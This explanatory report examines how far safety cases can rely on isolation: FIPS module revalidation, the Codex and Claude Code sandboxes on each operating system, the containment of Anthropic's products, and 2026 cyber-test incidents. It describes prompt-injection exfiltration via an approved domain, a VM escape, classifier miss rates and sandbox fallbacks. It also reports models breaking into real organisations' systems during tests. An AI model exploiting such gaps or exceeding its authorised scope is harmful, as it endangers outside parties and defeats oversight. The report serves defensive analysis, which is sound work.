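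The choice is worse when the patch repairs the module itself, as it may if the module comes with the operating system. Until the programme accepts the repaired version, the certificate still covers the flawed one. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted, so an agency must either install the repair and fall out of compliance or stay compliant by running software with a known flaw. Once the programme accepts the repair, the repaired version becomes compliant and the flawed one normally comes off the certificate. The vendor can keep the flawed version there only by showing that a rule in the security policy prevents attackers from using the flaw.

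A cryptographic module can wait many months for validation. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records at least 341 days in the programme's queue between June 2025 and May 2026, including 250 days waiting for review to begin. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives a longer example. The widely used OpenSSL library added encryption designed to resist quantum computers in April 2025, but received its validation certificate only in November 2026, about 19 months later. Many users then had to wait for their own suppliers, because updating the library on the host computer does not update a copy built into a supplier's product.

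Those were validations of a hardware maker's module and of new features. A small fix should take less time to validate, but even a modest delay matters if fixes are frequent. If a module needs a security fix every six months and each revalidation takes two months, users who always install the newest version spend a third of their time on an unvalidated one. If revalidation takes longer than the gap between fixes, they never run a validated version.

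The programme has tried to shorten the delay in several ways, most directly through a special route for fixing publicly listed vulnerabilities. The vendor may change only what the repair requires, and the laboratory tests the affected requirements and runs a reduced set of regression tests. The vendor also doesn't have to meet most guidance published since the original submission, which helps considerably because NIST changed its guidance on four dates in 2026 alone. NIST may also leave a certificate active while the vendor prepares a correction, depending on how serious the problem is, how soon the correction will arrive and whether the vendor reported the problem itself. This avoids disrupting users, but it means an active certificate can cover a module with a known flaw.

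To reduce the general backlog, the programme began issuing interim validations in June 2024 for modules submitted before that year. NIST reviews these submissions only for completeness and relies more on the laboratory's work. The certificates last two years instead of five, unless the vendor submits a fuller report. The shorter term makes sense given the weaker review, but buyers have to notice the difference. NIST says the scheme has greatly sped up its processing.

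Automation could help more. NIST and the laboratories are developing software to generate and check test evidence in a standard form, which could eventually let vendors run much of the regression testing whenever they change their code. In slides from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, Lawlor (October 2025) described the system as a prototype and advised vendors to plan for vulnerabilities and revalidation from the start. *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026), from the laboratory atsec, reports that NIST has since published one status report and a draft of the next. Until such a system is in routine use, vendors must send even urgent repairs through a laboratory and wait for the programme to update the certificate.

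## One coding agent on macOS, Linux and Windows

A coding agent may depend on the operating system for most of its isolation, but a buyer usually has only the developer's documentation. For a cryptographic module, a buyer can look up the operating systems on which a laboratory tested it. OpenAI's Codex is a useful case because OpenAI has published both the limits it intends and how it enforces them on each system. Codex runs on a programmer's own computer as a command-line program, desktop app or code editor extension. It passes messages between the programmer and a model in the cloud, and runs the commands that the model requests.

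Codex changes quickly, so anyone relying on OpenAI's documentation from earlier in 2026 has to check it against the installed version. Codex had reached version 0.169.1 by 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### The limits OpenAI intends

*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, by the engineer Wiesen, describes the default limits in the Windows version. OpenAI published it on 13 May 2026, according to Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). Commands can read files almost anywhere, but they can write only in the workspace, the folder in which the user started Codex. They have no internet access unless the user allows it. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, still described a default mode confined to the workspace,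 with approval needed for internet access.

The first of these is a permission and protects nothing. A command can open a password file or a client's documents, and only the network limit keeps it from sending their contents to an outside address. Anything that weakens the network limit therefore weakens the protection of every readable file on the disk.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood on 26 May 2026, the workspace the agent can write to includes temporary folders such as /tmp, so the claim "the agent can write only in the project folder" would be false even on a correctly configured machine. Some folders inside the workspace are read-only, however, including .codex, which can hold Codex's settings for the project. Protecting that folder helps meet the requirement that an agent can't alter its own conditions of use.

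All the limits have exceptions. If a command needs more access, Codex asks the user for approval, or a second AI agent if the user has chosen automatic review. An approved command can run outside the sandbox. A full-access mode removes the sandbox. OpenAI's *Permissions*, as it stood on 2 July 2026, also excludes connected servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Codex always asks before making a destructive call to one of these tools if the tool is labelled destructive, so this safeguard depends on the tool's author labelling it correctly. Web search is also separate, and by default uses an index of pages that OpenAI maintains.

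### macOS has a sandbox built in

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system, so the user has nothing to install. Codex writes rules to match the selected mode, and macOS applies them to the command and every process it starts. If Seatbelt can't enforce the rules, Codex does not run the command.

A safety case could therefore include the claim that "on macOS, in the default mode, the operating system blocks commands from writing outside the workspace and from opening outside connections, unless somebody approves an exception." The refusal also justifies the claim that Codex fails closed when Seatbelt cannot enforce the rules. Both claims rely on OpenAI's descriptions of its own product, but administrators can check the limits on their own company's machines with a Codex feature that runs any chosen command inside the sandbox.

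### Two Linux machines can differ

Linux needs more setup. Codex runs commands through bubblewrap, a program that restricts their view of the file system, and filters their system calls with seccomp. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, as it stood on 26 May 2026, tells users to install bubblewrap first. If Codex can't find it, it uses its own helper, which works only if the kernel lets ordinary users create "user namespaces". These are private environments in which a program has some of an administrator's powers, but only inside the environment. Some Linux distributions restrict this feature.

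Two versions of Ubuntu, a popular distribution, show the effect. On Ubuntu 25.04, installing bubblewrap from Ubuntu's package store should be enough, because the system already includes a security profile that lets bubblewrap create the namespaces. On Ubuntu 24.04, Codex may still warn that it can't create one until an administrator copies and loads that profile. The administrator could instead lift the restriction for the whole computer, but OpenAI recommends the profile where it is available. Lifting the restriction would let the agent's sandbox run but would also remove a protection from every other program, which a safety case about the agent alone could easily miss.

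Codex's behaviour without a working sandbox is also less clear-cut on Linux than on macOS. It shows a warning at start-up, can use Landlock in some set-ups where its usual method doesn't work, and refuses certain combinations of file rules that it can't enforce. Before writing "fails closed" for a Linux machine, a safety-case author should run a command on one that shows the warning and see what happens.

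If Codex runs inside a Docker container, the container's settings may block the operations Codex's sandbox needs. OpenAI then advises users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex in full-access mode inside it. That mode has the same name on an unprotected laptop, so, like the "local" option in AISI's testing software, the setting doesn't show whether anything isolates the agent. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could still send out anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials, and tells users to use this setup only with projects they trust.

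The sandboxing mechanism has also changed. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described a Linux sandbox that used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Version 0.115 of Codex switched to bubblewrap and dropped support for the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows. A November 2025 test report headed "Codex on Linux" would therefore cover a different sandbox from the one in version 0.115, even though the product and operating system are the same.

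The same settings file can give different protection on different operating systems. Programmers often keep passwords in files whose names end in .env, and an administrator can use a single pattern to forbid commands from reading them. OpenAI explains that on Linux and Windows, Codex may have to turn the pattern into a list of matching files before the sandbox starts, searching only a set number of folder levels down. The rule then covers the files found in that search. OpenAI describes no such step for macOS.

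The July documentation describes "permission profiles", a newer way to write these rules. If any file that Codex loads still contains a setting from the older system, Codex normally ignores the profile and applies the older settings. Administrators can prevent this by deploying a managed list of permitted profiles. Without such a list, a profile alone is poor evidence of what a laptop enforces.

### Windows before the sandbox

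When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox. Users either approved nearly every command, including those that only read files, or gave Codex full access without approvals. A safety case would have had to rely on users reviewing commands carefully and, where they had given full access, on the model behaving well.

The team examined three isolation tools that Windows already had and rejected all of them. AppContainer provides a real boundary, but it suits applications that know in advance what they need, whereas Codex runs shells, package installers and whatever else the task requires. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, provides a stronger boundary, but Codex has to work directly on the user's own files with the user's own tools. Windows Home also doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

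The remaining tool, Mandatory Integrity Control, gives programs and files a level of trust and stops less trusted programs from writing to more trusted files. OpenAI could have confined the agent by running its commands at a low level and marking the workspace as low too. But every other low-trust program on the computer could then have written to the user's project in that workspace. A safety case limited to what the agent can do would not have covered this new risk.

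### Enforced write limits with an advisory network limit

OpenAI's first working design avoided asking for administrator rights, so OpenAI calls it the "unelevated" sandbox. Windows gives each user and group an identity and keeps a list for each file of which identities may do what. Codex created an extra identity that belonged to no person and gave it permission to write in the workspace. It then ran commands under a restriction that makes Windows check every write twice. A write succeeds only if:

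*U* and (*E* or *L* or *S*)

Here *U* means that the user may write to the file, *E* that the group "Everyone" may, *L* that the current login session may, and *S* that the sandbox's identity may. For a typical document outside the workspace, only *U* is true, so Windows refuses the write. Inside the workspace, *S* is also true, so the write succeeds.

The sandbox can't protect a folder outside the workspace that is open to Everyone, because *E* in the formula is then true. OpenAI's *Windows*, as it stood on 26 May 2026, describes a warning that Codex shows when it finds such folders, and advises users to remove the permission where appropriate. Vaughan (2026) lists this gap under the unelevated sandbox, but OpenAI's page doesn't restrict the warning to that version, and Wiesen describes the same three alternatives in the later design. Both versions therefore have a condition of use that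 no folder outside the workspace is open to Everyone, and somebody has to check this on each laptop.

Network access was harder to restrict. Windows Firewall could have blocked it, but installing firewall rules generally requires administrator rights. Codex instead changed the settings that common networking tools use, so that those tools would fail and the user would have to approve any connection. Wiesen calls this limit "advisory" because it works only if programs follow the settings. Even well-meant software sometimes bypasses them, and the design was not meant to withstand hostile code.

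This means a control argument cannot rely on the network limit. An author could still cite it as protection against accidents, such as by claiming that a routine package installation will fail without approval. With an advisory network limit and a readable disk, the author has no enforced barrier to cite against file theft.

### A firewall rule that needed a separate user

The team could not simply add a firewall rule to the unelevated design. Windows Firewall can select traffic by user or by program, but commands ran as the programmer, so a rule for that user would also have cut off the programmer's browser. A rule for one program would have missed the others that the agent starts, or blocked a tool such as Python everywhere on the machine. The "elevated" sandbox solves this by giving the commands users of their own:

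1. An administrator approves the set-up. Codex creates two local Windows users, one meant to be offline and one online, and firewall rules that block all outbound traffic from the offline user.
2. When the model requests a command, Codex starts a small helper program as one of those users.
3. The helper applies the double check on writes and starts the command. Any program the command starts has the same limits.

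The change also affected which files commands can read. A new Windows user can't normally open another user's personal folder, so the set-up grants the sandbox users access to a list of common folders in the background. OpenAI calls this list best-effort, so commands may fail to read a folder on Windows that they could read on macOS. A failed read isn't evidence that the file is protected, because the person running the agent can open the folder to the sandbox for the rest of the session.

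The table gives a sentence that a safety case could include for each stage of the Windows product, and one that it could not.

| Stage | True | Not true |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025, with approvals | "A person approves nearly every command." | "The operating system limits what commands can do." |
| September 2025, full access | "Commands have the user's permissions." | "A person reviews commands before they run." |
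| Unelevated | "Windows blocks writes outside the workspace and temporary folders, except in folders open to Everyone." | "Commands cannot reach the network." |
| Elevated | "Windows Firewall blocks outbound traffic from commands that run as the offline user." | "The sandbox works on any Windows laptop without an administrator." |

Wiesen's account is unusually frank about the unelevated sandbox, which makes it good evidence of the design's limits. It is weaker evidence that the elevated sandbox is secure, because it reports no attempt to attack that sandbox.

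### When a laptop gets the weaker version

If Codex can't finish the elevated set-up, it can fall back to the unelevated sandbox and keep working, as OpenAI explained in May 2026. The fallback fails partly open, because the write limit stays in place but the network limit becomes advisory instead of enforced.

The agent usually ends up in the weaker Windows sandbox because the user declined the administrator prompt or company policy forbids new local users or firewall changes. A company that manages its laptops strictly may therefore have the weaker sandbox on many of them. OpenAI also reports that a working sandbox can stop working after someone moves a project, changes folder permissions or alters a Windows policy. A safety case can list these changes as conditions that would invalidate it.

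Spot checks can easily miss the problem. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 laptops have fallen back. A random sample of ten would miss all of them about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If the IT department tests only its own machines, where everyone has administrator rights, it may never see a fallback. An ordinary networking tool will fail to connect under either version, so an administrator learns more by confirming that the elevated mode is active and that the firewall rule exists. In July 2026, Vaughan described a setting that lets administrators require the elevated version and forbid the fallback.

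Users can also run Codex in WSL2, the current version of WSL, where it uses the Linux sandbox and the Linux conditions apply. On an older page, OpenAI called the Windows sandbox experimental and recommended WSL or a Docker container for secure isolation. By May 2026, OpenAI recommended the native Windows sandbox as the default choice.

### A third Windows option

In May, Wiesen wrote that Windows lacked a suitable ready-made sandbox. On 2 June, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of one, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer specifies what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits through one of several forms of isolation. The lightest, process isolation, is intended for coding agents. Small virtual machines for riskier work were still planned.

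OpenAI began adding MXC to Codex in September, according to commit messages (programmers' notes on each change to the code) reproduced in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026). If a user explicitly selects MXC, Codex won't switch to another sandbox when a command fails. A separate preference for MXC wherever it is available is off by default.

According to those notes, the administrator's setting that permits only the elevated sandbox doesn't restrict MXC, so a laptop could comply with that setting while using a sandbox that an existing safety case doesn't cover. MXC also can't stop commands from connecting to other services on the same computer, so Codex allows those connections by default under MXC, although its network rules otherwise block them by default. An author who claimed that "commands cannot reach local databases" would have to remove the claim for laptops using MXC, even though the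 operating system and the agent are the same.

### Claude Code's different defaults

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses similar tools, but Anthropic's *Settings reference*, as it stood on 28 November 2026, states that it runs commands without a sandbox unless somebody turns one on. A user who moves from Codex to Claude Code on the same Mac and accepts both products' defaults therefore loses the operating system's limits on commands.

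Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2, where it also needs a networking program called socat. The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so commands run there without it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, as it stood on 25 November, directs Windows users to WSL2, a container or a virtual machine.

Even when it is on, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools for reading and editing files run outside it and are governed by permission rules instead. Connected servers and hooks (commands that the user has set to run at certain points) also run outside it. A test in which a shell command fails to change a protected file is therefore no evidence about the file-editing tool. Codex's sandbox covers Codex's own file operations as well as shell commands, but not connected servers.

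Inside the sandbox, commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds. By default they can read the rest of the disk, including files that hold credentials. No outside domain is approved in advance. When a command tries to reach a new one, Claude Code usually asks the user, but in one permission mode it refuses automatically, and in another, which bypasses permission checks, it allows the connection. An administrator can replace this behavior with a strict list of allowed domains.

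The products differ most in what happens when the sandbox can't start. By default, Claude Code runs commands anyway, without isolation. If an administrator enables the failIfUnavailable setting, Claude Code exits with an error instead. The setting works only when the sandbox is also switched on, and on native Windows enabling both prevents Claude Code from starting. If the sandbox passes the first check and then fails while loading, the session stays open, but Claude Code blocks every command that should run in the sandbox. Anthropic notes an exception for sessions on its own servers, which may start with a warning and without the user's file and network rules.

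That setting still leaves another way for commands to leave the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may by default retry it outside, with approval depending on the permission mode. A "strict" setting turns this off. Developers can also list commands in their own settings to run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic describes this list as a convenience and not a security boundary. A company that wants to claim "every shell command runs in the sandbox" therefore needs four conditions:

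- The sandbox is switched on.
- Claude Code exits if the sandbox cannot start.
- Claude cannot retry commands outside it.
- No developer has listed commands to exclude.

Anthropic advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone for fully unattended work. It offers a separate program, still a research preview in November 2026, that encloses all of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and the connected servers it starts. On macOS the program checks its built-in list of protected files at each write, but on Linux it builds the list at launch, and Anthropic tells users to review anything the session created. If its settings file is missing, the program starts with strict default limits, so Anthropic warns users that a clean start doesn't prove their own settings loaded.

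### Platform by platform

The table compares the two products, using OpenAI's documentation from May to July 2026 and Anthropic's from November. "Dependent on a setting" means the limit holds only if somebody has configured the product or the computer correctly. The last column covers servers the user has connected to the agent.

| Product and platform | Private files unreadable | Writes confined | Network closed | Child processes covered | Connected servers covered |
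|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, macOS | Dependent on a setting | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Absent |
| Codex, Linux and WSL2 | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Absent |
| Codex, Windows, elevated | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Enforced | Enforced | Absent |
| Codex, Windows, unelevated | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Advisory | Enforced for writes, advisory for network | Absent |
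| Codex, full access | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Claude Code, macOS | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Absent |
| Claude Code, Linux and WSL2 | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Dependent on a setting | Absent |
| Claude Code, native Windows | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

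The same entry can require different work depending on the agent and operating system. Codex's ability to confine writes depends on folder permissions on Windows, and on a helper program and the kernel on Linux. For Claude Code on a Mac, it depends on somebody turning on the sandbox. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't help an administrator meet the others.

"The agent is sandboxed" would be true of the first four rows, and of Claude Code on macOS and Linux once someone turns its sandbox on. But in the unelevated row, no enforced control prevents a hostile command from sending out a file it has read. Claude Code also has a setting that removes the file limits but keeps the network limits, so a session can be "sandboxed" while its commands can write anywhere the user can.

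A usable claim states its conditions: "On the company's Windows 11 laptops, with Codex in its default mode and the elevated sandbox required, Windows Firewall blocks outbound connections from shell commands and the programs they start, unless somebody approves an exception." Without "and the elevated sandbox required", the claim would become false as soon as one user declined the administrator prompt.

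## One model in three products with different isolation

Anthropic runs the same Claude models in three products that isolate them in different ways. The chat website claude.ai can run code on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code works directly on a programmer's computer. Cowork, an agent for general office work, originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, compares the three and describes several failures.

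Some safeguards limit what the agent can do. Others, such as training the model, asking the user to approve each command, or having a second model review commands, only make a harmful action less likely. As with the software and interlocks of the Therac-20, an action does harm only if it gets past both kinds. With 100 harmful attempts and no isolation, checks that miss 17% let 17 through. Isolation that stops 95% would let only 5 through, even with no checks. But isolation doesn't prevent damage inside its boundary, such as damage to the files the agent is working on, so the checks still matter however strong the isolation is.

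### What each boundary protects

In claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container whose files last for one session. The container has no access to the user's disk, so a destructive command can at worst ruin that session's files. It mainly protects Anthropic's servers and other customers, and the user doesn't have to judge any commands. However, claude.ai also calls connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a mailbox. The container can't make that access safe, so the user still has to judge which services to link.

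Claude Code originally read files freely but asked for approval before writing, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because most Claude Code users are programmers who can tell what a command will do. The optional sandbox leaves them fewer commands to judge, but the project itself is still exposed, as it is in a microVM. Approval also can't protect against actions that don't wait for it, and between mid-2025 and January 2026 Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the project folder.

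Cowork's users may not understand shell commands, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The original virtual machine had access only to the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, while passwords stayed in the host's keychain. Users had to judge which folder to connect, and could make it read-only or forbid deletion. If an accountant connected a folder of client records with full access, the virtual machine would protect the rest of the computer but not those records.

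### How much approvals and automatic checks catch

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and reports an experiment with dangerous commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code.

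The decline over a session is a good reason to have fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84%, which would cut 50 prompts in a session to 8, though it gives no sample size. But this figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, and most testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session.

People may be better at reviewing larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but a safety case that relies on human review has better grounds for asking people to review a plan than a long series of individual commands.

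Auto mode replaces most approvals with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. It is now the built-in default for Claude Code in the terminal and VS Code. Anthropic's May article says the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which Claude exceeds what the user authorised while trying to help. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this figure comes from 52 real actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. With a sample that small, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 90%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

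Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Claude might have to cancel a user's old computing jobs, for example, when other people's jobs had similar names. The results vary enormously with the kind of action tested:

| Dangerous actions | Number | Caught by auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 83% |
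| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 94% |
| Commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 89% |
| Unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks, from Ji and colleagues | 142 | 19% |

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result directly with the 83%, because they chose tasks that would be hard to judge. They also found that 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that auto mode allowed were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can review them through version control. But some of the test files recorded jobs and stored data, so editing them could have the same effect as a dangerous shell command. The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did review. A safety case that includes the claim "a classifier reviews the agent's actions" therefore has to list the actions the classifier skips.

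Adding human approval on top of the classifier might not help much. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of them. If the two kinds of mistake were unrelated, the testers should have rejected about 16. The numbers are small, but commands that get past the classifier also seem more likely to get past people. Multiplying the two miss rates together would therefore overstate the protection.

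### A user tricked into asking

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt. This count covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work in general.

The exercise broke the assumption that an instruction typed by the user reflects what the user wants. Human approval and model-level checks both rely on this assumption. The deceived user is the person who approves the action, and the classifier compares the action with that user's request. The employee still met the assumption in the operating-system profile discussed earlier, that the user is not hostile or wilfully negligent.

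Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have held. Even those limits could fail if the deceived user can approve a new domain, though a strict domain list set by an administrator would prevent that. By August, Anthropic had also designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The check therefore depends less on the user's intent, but the classifier still has to recognise what the command does.

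### Data that left through a permitted destination

Cowork's virtual machine allowed connections only to approved domains, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. An outside party found that hidden instructions in a document could lead Claude to upload the user's files to someone else's account on that service. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

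The failed assumption was that data is safe if it goes to an approved destination. Anthropic now treats approval of a domain as permission to use every function available there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to its service only if they carry the session's own credential. A safety case could then replace "data can go only to approved domains" with the stronger claim that "commands can use Anthropic's service only through the user's own session". The proxy doesn't cover other companies' services. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that an agent can send data to any domain its operator allows.

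Anthropic describes this as a risk it missed. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security company PromptArmor published two days after Cowork's launch, instead attributes it to known but unresolved isolation flaws. Anthropic needed a better search for defeaters if it missed the risk, but if PromptArmor is right, Anthropic had already found the defeater and the problem was launching without resolving it.

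### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

The agent loop is the program that passes messages between the user and the model and carries out the model's requests. Cowork originally ran the loop inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and kept code execution inside the virtual machine, so Claude can still respond and help with the fault when the virtual machine fails to start. Anthropic also moved the local connected servers out of the virtual machine, which had been hard to audit there and sometimes needed to work with programs on the host.

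According to Anthropic, moving the loop had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. But the agent also acts in other ways. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes file reads and writes, web fetches and local connected servers as running on the host, under a permission system in the application. The effect on a safety case would be:

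| Claim about the original design | After the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands can reach only connected folders and permitted domains | Survives | The virtual machine still enforces both limits |
| Passwords in the host's keychain never enter the virtual machine | Survives, but supports less | The agent loop now runs on the same side of the boundary as the keychain |
| Claude's file tools can reach only connected folders | Needs new evidence | The application now enforces this limit |
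| Web fetches follow the company's network rules | Needs new evidence | The application now enforces these too |
| No program outside the virtual machine can grant the agent an exception | Lapses | The agent loop and its permission system are now outside |
| The virtual machine confines local connected servers | Lapses | They run on the host |
| If the virtual machine cannot start, the agent stops | Lapses | Shell commands stop, but file and web tools keep working |

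Testers could support the claim about file tools by trying to open files outside the connected folders while the virtual machine is switched off. They should include shortcuts inside a connected folder that lead outside it, because Anthropic warns that software must follow shortcuts before checking a path.

Anthropic's own incidents are a reason to want that evidence, because standard components such as hypervisors held while the software Anthropic had built around them failed. The redesign moved file and web access from behind a hypervisor to behind a permission system in Anthropic's application. This doesn't show that the permission system is weak, but the article includes no tests to support the word "minimal". However, if an agent often fails to start, people may switch to a less isolated one, so reliability has some safety value.

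The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* that researchers at Accomplish AI showed in July 2026 that Cowork's agent could escape its local virtual machine and read files elsewhere on a Mac. Anthropic closed the researchers' report without a direct fix, but the next version ran in the cloud by default. For the affected local version, the finding also rebuts the claim about shell commands in the table's first row, which had still appeared to hold after the redesign.

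By October, Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes the agent loop and the code both running in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, with all outgoing traffic passing through a proxy that the sandbox can't change. Claude can still reach connected folders on the user's computer, but only through the desktop app, so the claim that it can't reach other folders depends on that app rather than on the cloud sandbox.

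Some Cowork sessions still run locally. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers lost the local option for new tasks on 6 October, but can finish tasks they had already started on their computers. Existing desktop deployments at companies may still run locally. A safety case for Cowork has to state which kind of session it covers. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a session can't switch between local and cloud partway through, so an administrator needs to record its mode only once.

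### Activity that security teams cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect Cowork's virtual machine only as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

In June, Anthropic's audit logs didn't cover Cowork, and neither did its Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve activity records. Anthropic reports that the Compliance API covered Cowork by October, but endpoint software still couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. It also can't monitor cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's computers.

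A company that adopts Cowork may therefore have a stronger case that a bad command won't reach the rest of a laptop, but it may no longer be able to claim that its security team would see an attack on any laptop as it happened. If the company's response plan assumes an alert within minutes, logs collected the next morning are too late.

### What outside evidence adds

Anthropic is describing its own products, and it chose which incidents to report. Its admissions of failure are fairly credible because they are against its commercial interest. Its claims that standard components withstood attacks are harder to assess because the article doesn't include the number of attacks. The developer Willison (2026) called the account "fantastic" and complained that sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for others to know how far to trust them. Outsiders can use good documentation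 to decide what to test, but it doesn't replace the testing itself.

Paying another organisation to run tests still leaves some questions open. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack Claude. None of 720 attempts (72 scenarios, each repeated ten times) succeeded against any of three models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model. Anthropic reports that even with permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The results are good evidence that the models resist these particular attacks, but they show little about what auto mode adds. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

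A pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gives better evidence about the classifier. Apollo shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen auto mode, and kept others secret for a second test. On the secret set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to the secret attacks, so the improvement probably extends beyond the shared ones. The same method would suit Cowork's file permissions, where some claims need new evidence after the redesign.

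## The 2026 cyber tests that were not cut off from the internet

Anthropic's products combine isolation with checks on what the model does. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic switched off the checks that normally block hacking to measure what its models could do without them. Only isolation then protected everyone outside the test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of the test machines had internet access by mistake, and that its models had used that access to break into the systems of three real organisations.

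### What Anthropic's review found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access.

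Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It examined 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents spread across six runs. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A scan for traces such as public internet addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

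| Model | Runs | What happened, in outline |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems ran |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real |

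The July review depended on knowing which runs might have had internet access, and Anthropic's list of those runs was incomplete. The wider search looked for signs of a connection in the transcripts, so it did not require knowing in advance which environments had internet access.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a model with an open connection will misuse it, because many of the runs may have had no working connection.

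### One assumption supported the whole argument

Written out as a safety case, the reasoning behind these tests would run roughly as follows:

- Claim: Testing the model without its hacking safeguards cannot harm anyone outside the test.
- Context: Capture-the-flag exercises in the partner's environments.
- Argument: The model can attack only the machines it can reach, and all of those are fictional.
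- Assumption: The environment has no connection to the internet.

Anthropic acknowledges that running a model this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so someone had to establish before each test that the environment was contained. Neither company knew that the internet connection was open. The statement in the prompt repeated the assumption that it was closed, without providing evidence.

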